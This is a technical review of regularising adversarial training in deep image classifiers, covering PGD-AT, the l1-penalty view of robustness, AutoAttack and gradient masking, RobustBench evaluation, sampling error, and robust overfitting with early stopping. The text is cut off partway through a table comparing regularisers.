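# Regularising adversarial training in deep vision models: methods, comparisons and the cost in clean accuracy

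## Adversarial training and its two measures of accuracy

Adversarial training trains an image classifier, usually a deep neural network, to label images correctly even after someone has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to cause an error with the network's current weights, and the network then trains on the altered image with the original label. Researchers widely regard this as the most effective practical defence against such attacks, but it has two persistent faults. The network overfits, meaning it fits its training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones, and it classifies ordinary images less accurately than a network that never trained on attacks. The usual remedy for both is regularisation, in a broad sense that includes much more than a penalty on the weights.

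### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed a photograph of a panda by 0.007 per colour value, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, although the two pictures look the same to a human.

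Most networks tolerate a great deal of random noise, yet for virtually any image a tiny, chosen perturbation can change the predicted label (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). Random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out, while chosen changes all push the output the same way. For the same reason, training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random noise of the attack's full size, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

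A threat model defines which changes the attacker may make. In this field, it nearly always consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Researchers also usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights.

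The standard budget on small images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. Image files store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and training code rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by at most eight levels, or 0.031 on the rescaled range. The attacker may spend the full allowance on all 3,072 values at once, and the change then has a Euclidean length of

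$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74.$$

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, about 0.50, on the same images, so the corners of the ℓ∞ box lie about three and a half times as far out as that budget allows. They halved the ℓ∞ budget to 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, but a 224×224 image has about 150,000 values, so the longest permitted change is about 6.1 in ℓ2 norm.

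These budgets are conventions. They cover small changes to pixel values but not, for example, rotations, and training against one kind of perturbation may give little protection against another. Calling a network "robust" is meaningful only with a stated norm and budget.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated threat model, and robust error is the remainder. The threat model always allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged, so a network's true robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy.

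Nobody can compute the worst allowed change to each image in reasonable time for a large network, so real attacks search for it without a guarantee of finding it. A weak search misses some changes that would fool the network and makes the network look more robust than it is, which is why most papers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, lists both clean and robust accuracy.

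### The min-max objective and one training update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the perturbation. L is the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network. If the whole expression came close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network.

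Plain adversarial training, or PGD-AT, solves the inner problem approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of images, one update goes like this:

1. **Random start.** Draw an initial δ at random, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at x + δ. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value of δ by a step α in that direction: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))$.
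3. **Projection.** Clip every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to ε, and clip x + δ to valid pixel values. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. **Weight update.** Treat the finished x + δ as a normal training image with label y, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and take one ordinary training step.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Step 2 uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each value separately. As long as the loss is roughly linear, the attack therefore raises the loss most by changing every value by the same amount. A single step of size ε gives the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues.

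This procedure might not work, because the inner problem has many local maxima and PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Step 4 also ignores how the worst δ shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, permits this if the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence for the shortcut is empirical. In practice, the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

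Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. A seven-step attack plus the weight update takes eight gradient computations, where ordinary training takes one. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, put the training time of PGD-AT and similar methods at 3 to 30 times that of ordinary training, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention factors of up to 50.

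### Why adversarial training is already a regulariser

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation has an exact solution, and the solution looks very much like a penalty on the weights. Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, with labels y = ±1. Its margin on an input is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by

$$y\,(w\cdot\delta)=\sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i .$$

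Each δᵢ appears in one term only and may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The best choice is δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ), which makes each term equal to −ε|wᵢ|. Adding them up gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin.

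Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved a general version for convex losses and any norm. Their version replaces the ℓ1 norm with the dual of the attack's norm, which for an ℓ2 attack is the ℓ2 norm itself. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave coefficients almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, a standard regression method with an ℓ1 penalty. The match between attack and penalty also appears in classification. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports a test on handwritten 3s and 7s with clean error held near 4%. Error under FGSM was 43% with an ℓ1 penalty and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty.

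The resemblance is only partial, because a Lasso-style penalty is added outside the loss and keeps shrinking the weights throughout training. In adversarial training the ℓ1 term is inside the loss, so its effect weakens once the classifier's margins are large enough for the loss to flatten. This made a large practical difference in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, while an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept the network's training error above 5%.

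An example shows how the ℓ1 term affects which features a classifier uses. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposed data with one strong feature and many weak ones. In this example, the strong feature equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also 10,000 weak features, each a normal random number with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.997% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

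Now give the attacker a budget of ε = 0.08, and compare two classifiers whose absolute weights both add up to 1:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Typical margin | Margin after attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 10,000 weak features | 99.997% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.003% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 1 | 0.92 | 95% |

Both lose exactly 0.08 of margin, because both have an ℓ1 norm of 1. The strong feature's margin is larger than that loss, but each unit of weight on the weak features adds only 0.04 to the average margin and loses 0.08 under attack. A learner that minimises the worst-case loss therefore does best to drop the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on data of this kind. Ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives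 95% on both, so the regularisation that makes the classifier robust also lowers its clean accuracy.

For a deep network, the derivation holds only to first order. An attack with a small budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the image, so adversarial training penalises sensitivity to the input. This sometimes improves accuracy on clean images too. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the clean error of a large digit classifier from 1.14% to 0.78%. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar benefit when training data were scarce, but it shrank as they added data, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

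### Datasets, networks and typical results

Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so only 500 training images per class. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, also with 500 training images per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, and adversarial training on it takes so much computation that many papers omit it.

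The usual small network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer "residual" network, in which shortcuts carry each block's input past the block. PreActResNet-18 is a close variant. The usual larger network is WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as a basic residual network. Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that a network that was too small learned nothing useful from PGD attacks and predicted one class for every image, although the same network trained well on clean images.

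With their wide network on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. PGD-AT gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. More recent runs of the same method look much the same. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, report these averages over three runs, each taken at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack:

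| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% | 27.27% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32% | 17.07% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% | 20.00% |

These baselines are well below the best results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and a great many synthetic training images. The same approach reached 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Most comparisons of regularisers still use smaller networks and the original training images, which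 make it easier to trace a one-point gain to its cause.

### What counts as a regulariser

In this report, a regulariser is any addition or change to training meant to improve results on unseen images rather than to fit the training set more closely. This is broader than the textbook definition, a penalty term added to the loss, which excludes even PGD-AT because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, its objective doesn't split into a loss and a separate penalty. Our definition includes penalties on the loss, weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over training, and softer labels, which move some probability from the true class to the others. It also includes changes to the data, such as cropping and mixing existing images or adding generated ones. It excludes using a bigger network, because that also makes the training set easier to fit.

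Most of these methods address overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that robust error on CIFAR-10 test images fell to a low of 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, by about eight percentage points in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Researchers disagree about how much of this drop is inherent in the task and how much of it better training could recover. A regulariser that reduces overfitting may leave the drop unchanged or make it larger.

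## How robust accuracy is measured

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it gives is an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that computing the exact figure is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known) even for a single-layer network.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting the correctly classified images for which they can prove that no allowed change alters the prediction. This bound is often far below the true figure, so comparisons of regularisers nearly always use attacks instead. However, an attack can work well on one network and badly on another, which makes the second look more robust than it is.

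### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Gradient masking means that this gradient is useless to the attack (zero, random or misleading) although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Extreme confidence is enough to cause it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where zᵢ is the logit, or raw score, for class i, and pᵢ is the probability that the network computes from it. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the reverse on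 a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero and PGD achieved little, but simply dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

Some defences have masking built into their design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masking. Some used operations with no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran long computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers found a way around each type. When an operation had no gradient, for example, they ran the network normally and substituted a smooth approximation only when computing gradients. Their attacks overcame six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Plain adversarial training, one of the two defences that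 did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
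- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Many later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't catch every case of gradient obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had already warned of this.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence, but these tests could still overestimate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, using only known tools. They also found that many defences published in combination with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

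### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed many poor evaluations on badly chosen attack settings and reliance on one kind of attack. Their AutoAttack fixes all settings in advance and runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four are forms of Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One form maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

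$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so high confidence alone can't hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget. FAB uses gradients but still works against some kinds of gradient masking. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that move the network's output scores closer to a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 queries.

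The results of Croce and Hein on five CIFAR-10 networks show why the combination helps. All figures are percentages, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
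| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

APGD with cross-entropy loss barely affected the network of Pang and colleagues, while APGD with DLR loss fooled it on every image. On the network of Xiao and colleagues, Square was the most effective attack and FAB produced no adversarial examples. On plain PGD-AT, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other. Using the full set lowers robust accuracy by another 0.24 points because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

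Across 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one from a PGD attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein used the same AutoAttack settings throughout, so the results didn't depend on how well someone tuned the attack to each defence.

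A ranking under PGD can disappear under AutoAttack, even among ordinary variants of adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, MART, which gives more weight to misclassified training images, reached 53.61% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 51.81% for PGD-AT. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, with 46.70% for MART and 46.74% for PGD-AT.

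### When a defence needs an adaptive test

AutoAttack works best on a network that has useful gradients and always gives the same output for the same input. It is less reliable on defences that round their inputs to a few levels, add randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and Hein made a version for randomised networks that averages 20 gradients at every step, and it lowered the reported accuracy in all nine of their tests. However, such averaging is not always enough. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they examined.

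Sudden jumps in a network's output cause a similar problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposed a classifier that uses its own predicted labels to compute class centres for each batch of images. A small change to an image can flip a label and abruptly move a centre, and Wang warned that a standard test would make the classifier seem more robust than it is. Wang therefore added attacks on several substitute models that do have usable gradients.

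AutoAttack can also overestimate the robust accuracy of a network that seems to meet its assumptions. Xiao and colleagues' network has an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so small input changes cause large jumps in the output. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy as 18.50%, but Square Attack with 30 random restarts lowered that to 7.40%. In response, Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

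Most regularisers change only the training and leave an ordinary deterministic network, so AutoAttack suits them well, but they can still mask gradients by accident. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength. One easy check is to publish the result of each attack separately and confirm that more iterations make the attack stronger. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does both, with up to 200 iterations.

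### RobustBench's rules and the objection to its threat model

RobustBench has separate tracks for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions such as fog. The ℓ∞ track covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at the usual budgets, and the ℓ2 track uses a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR. No track covers Tiny-ImageNet, so results on it come from each paper's own tests.

The maintainers exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random outputs, and networks that run an optimisation loop at test time. Entrants must have a public paper and share their trained weights, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, marked as unverified. Each entry gives the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy under any attack so far, along with the architecture, any extra training data and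 a flag for doubtful evaluations. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises the leaderboard for lacking ordinarily trained networks, which makes the loss of clean accuracy hard to see. The CIFAR-10 list that Croce and colleagues publish does include one, with 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy.

The best-known objection is to the threat model. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because the altered images are easy to detect. They attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10 and trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of its internal activations. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector missed only 0.33% of the altered images. It missed 47% for DeepFool and 41% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for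 very small changes. Lowering the budget did not remove AutoAttack's disadvantage.

They also argued that CIFAR-10's images are too small to be representative. A detector that saw only the images missed 11% of AutoAttack's attacks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, but 4.33% when the photographs were shrunk to 64×64.

The detection result is weaker than it looks because AutoAttack wasn't adapted to evade the detector, and Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers can get past many detectors by imitating the internal features of a real image from another class. The target network was also undefended, so tiny changes could fool it. This favours attacks that minimise the change, and the experiment doesn't show how the attacks would compare on an adversarially trained network. Single-step FGSM and ordinary PGD were about as easy to detect as AutoAttack, so detectability isn't a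 problem specific to AutoAttack.

Croce and colleagues defend the budget as a convention small enough to leave the true label unchanged. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. For comparing regularisers, a shared budget matters more than a realistic one, because a gain is hard to attribute to the method if the test changed too. The complaint about image size is harder to answer, because most of the evidence on regularisers comes from 32×32 images and a gain there may not carry over to ImageNet.

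Weaker attacks can also be useful for comparing networks that never had adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to rank.

### Checkpoints, seeds and sampling error

Two papers can run AutoAttack in the same way and still report robust accuracies that aren't comparable. The choice of checkpoint has the largest effect. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy was about eight points lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one. A regulariser that only prevented this late decline would improve the last checkpoint by about eight points and leave the best one unchanged, so a fair comparison needs results from both checkpoints.

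Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images adds a smaller bias, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score will be about 0.46 points too high on average. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images removes this bias but leaves fewer images for training.

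Results also vary by chance between training runs. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs per method and reported spreads of 0.08 to 0.42 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their method, RAAT, scored 47.94% and the older Cons-AT scored 47.72%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 0.19 points, so the 0.22-point gap could easily be chance. For their wider comparisons, they took many rival methods' figures from other papers, so differences in training code also affect the results. Randomness within AutoAttack has little effect. Over four seeds, Croce and colleagues found standard deviations of at most 0.018 points.

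The test set is itself a sample. If a network's robust accuracy is p, its standard error on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10{,}000}}=0.005$$

for p = 50% and the 10,000 CIFAR test images. That is half a percentage point, or a 95% interval of about one point either way. RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on a fixed set of 5,000 images, which raises the standard error to 0.7 points. It is about 1.6 points for the 1,024 images in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

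Two networks that face the same images allow a tighter comparison. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference. Let b be the share that only network A gets right and c the share that only network B gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A scores 51% and B 50%, and they differ on 10% of the images, so that b = 5.5% and c = 4.5%. The standard error is 0.32 points, about a third of the one-point lead. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.71 points, and the lead would look like noise. The paired calculation needs results for each image, which a table of overall accuracies doesn't provide. It compares only two trained networks, so the variation between training runs has to be measured separately.

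### Combining clean and robust accuracy

A method often wins on one accuracy and loses on the other, and many papers therefore combine the two. The arithmetic mean is the simplest choice. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, prefer the harmonic mean, 2CR/(C + R) for clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, because it penalises a model that gives up robustness for clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues report both for two earlier methods on CIFAR-10:

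| Method | Clean | Robust (AutoAttack) | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 85.50 | 37.20 | 61.35 | 51.84 |
| AWP | 81.11 | 50.09 | 65.60 | 61.93 |

AWP scores 4.25 points higher than MMA on the arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy, and 10.09 points higher on the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean equals A − (C − R)²/(4A), where A is the arithmetic mean, C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. MMA has the larger gap between its two accuracies, so its harmonic mean is 9.5 points below its arithmetic mean, compared with 3.7 for AWP.

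The arithmetic and harmonic means of clean and robust accuracy can also rank methods differently. In the same comparison, a method that combines distillation with weight averaging reached 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, while ReBAT reached 82.09% and 50.72%. The first method has the higher arithmetic mean (66.94 to 66.41), but ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean (62.70 to 62.56).

Both scores implicitly weight robust accuracy against clean accuracy. The arithmetic mean is the expected accuracy if attackers alter half of all inputs. At that rate AWP beats MMA, but if they altered fewer than about 25%, MMA would classify more inputs correctly. The arithmetic mean can also rate a network with no robustness as highly as a defended one. The undefended CIFAR-100 network of Lorenz and colleagues, with 79% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack, has an arithmetic mean of 39.5, the same as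 MMA's on that dataset in the table of Wang and colleagues. Its harmonic mean is zero. But the harmonic mean also applies a weighting that no user chose and that varies with the result. Near AWP's result, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as 2.6 points of clean accuracy, and near MMA's as much as 5.3.

Comparing methods by a full curve avoids choosing a fixed weight for robustness. One option is to plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that Dong and colleagues used such curves to evaluate defences. These curves can show that a method has higher robust accuracy than another at 8/255 but lower robust accuracy at smaller budgets, and they require no new training. Another option is to plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy as the strength of a regulariser varies. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout,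 that method is better whatever weight a user puts on robustness, but each point on the curve requires a full adversarial training run.

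## Robust overfitting and early stopping

An ordinary image classifier can usually train until it fits every training image without getting worse on new ones. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on new images declines late in the run. This is called robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that it occurs across datasets, attacks and network sizes.

In the main CIFAR-10 run, a WideResNet-28-10 was trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and was divided by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust error on test images dropped sharply at the first reduction, but soon began rising from 43.2% to 51.4%.

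The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In this table "best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust error, and all errors are percentages:

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
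| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, budget unclear | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

The ImageNet rows are the most dramatic and the least precise. Rice and colleagues continued training public networks rather than starting from scratch. The ℓ∞ network's robust error fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose, with a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points over the last five epochs. They give the ℓ2 network's perturbation budget as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

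A larger network doesn't eliminate robust overfitting. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, leaving a gap of seven points between best and final. Longer training and a wider network both make the training set easier to fit, but only longer training increased robust error.

### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

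Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that did best on held-out images instead of the final one. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest. The checkpoint they chose had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint, so a small validation set was enough to avoid nearly all of the damage from robust overfitting.

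Stopping early on CIFAR-10 gives lower clean accuracy, because clean accuracy keeps improving while robust accuracy falls. The difference was only half a point in the wide network above, but it was larger in the PreActResNet-18 runs in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), where PGD-AT had 81.61% clean accuracy at its best checkpoint and 84.67% at its last. On ImageNet, both accuracies fell late in training, and stopping early prevented both declines.

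Early stopping also changed how researchers judged earlier progress. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' original wide network had 54.2% under a similar attack, so TRADES looked like an advance of about 11 points. Rice and colleagues then got 42.3% by stopping plain PGD-AT early, using the same architecture and 20-step attack as for TRADES.

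TRADES depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6%. The public TRADES code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate drop and near the best checkpoint. Most of the apparent advance therefore came from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of the older method. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match "virtually all" recent algorithmic gains, although their detailed comparison is with TRADES.

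The comparison mostly holds under AutoAttack. In runs by Wang, Li and colleagues, the best TRADES checkpoint beat the best PGD-AT checkpoint on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points with PreActResNet-18 and 0.8 with WideResNet-34-10. PGD-AT was ahead by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The differences are small and don't consistently favour either method.

### Ordinary regularisers compared with early stopping

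Rice and colleagues also tested whether standard remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tuned the strength of each remedy:

- **ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties** discourage large weights. The ℓ2 version is also known as weight decay.
- **Cutout** blanks out a random square of each training image. The best square was 14 pixels wide, on images 32 pixels wide.
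- **Mixup** trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- **Semi-supervised data** adds 500,000 extra images, which an ordinary classifier labels.

| Method | Robust error, final | Robust error, best | Clean error, final | Clean error, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
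| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
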